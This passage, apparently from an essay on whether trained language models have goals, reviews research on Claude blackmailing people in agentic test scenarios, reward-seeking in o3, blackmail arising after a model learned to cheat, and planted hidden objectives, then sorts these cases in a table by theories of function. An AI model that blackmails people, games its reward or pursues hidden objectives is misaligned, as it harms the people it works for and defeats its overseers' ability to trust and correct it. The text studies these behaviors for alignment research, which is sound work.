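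Kutasov and colleagues also asked why the models had blackmailed people, and concluded that reward was probably not the cause. Safety training had covered conversations but hardly any situations in which Claude acted by itself. In those situations, Claude seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail came from a mechanism that next-word prediction had selected for continuing stories, and that later training had left in place where it was no longer wanted.

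Whether Claude now has the goals its developers intended depends partly on how far the improvement extends. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A model that refuses to blackmail people only in familiar settings may have a habit of refusing there rather than a goal of treating people well.

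Lindsey also notes that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. Good reasons in a model's written reasoning will therefore be weaker evidence of its goals, and researchers will depend more on its activations and its behavior in unfamiliar situations.

The table applies the main accounts to these cases, assuming that training counts as a kind of selection.

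| Case | Selected effects | Causal role | Makers' intentions | Organizational | Is it a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking in o3 (Højmark and colleagues) | Function, if tracking the grader raised reward | Beliefs about the grader help explain choices | Defect, or unfinished product | No function | Perhaps, as an end or a means |
| Blackmail after learning to cheat (Jose and Stastny) | Side effect, or partly malfunction | A persona feature may contribute | Defect | No function | Possible, but evidence is limited |
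| Planted objectives (Sheshadri and colleagues; Højmark and colleagues) | Function, where training favored the conduct | Contributes to the planted behavior | Function | No function | Yes by behavior; not from copying alone, for Butlin |
| Refusing blackmail after training on advice (Kutasov and colleagues) | Side effect | Mechanism unknown | Function | Function, if it helps sustain the company | Depends on how widely it holds |
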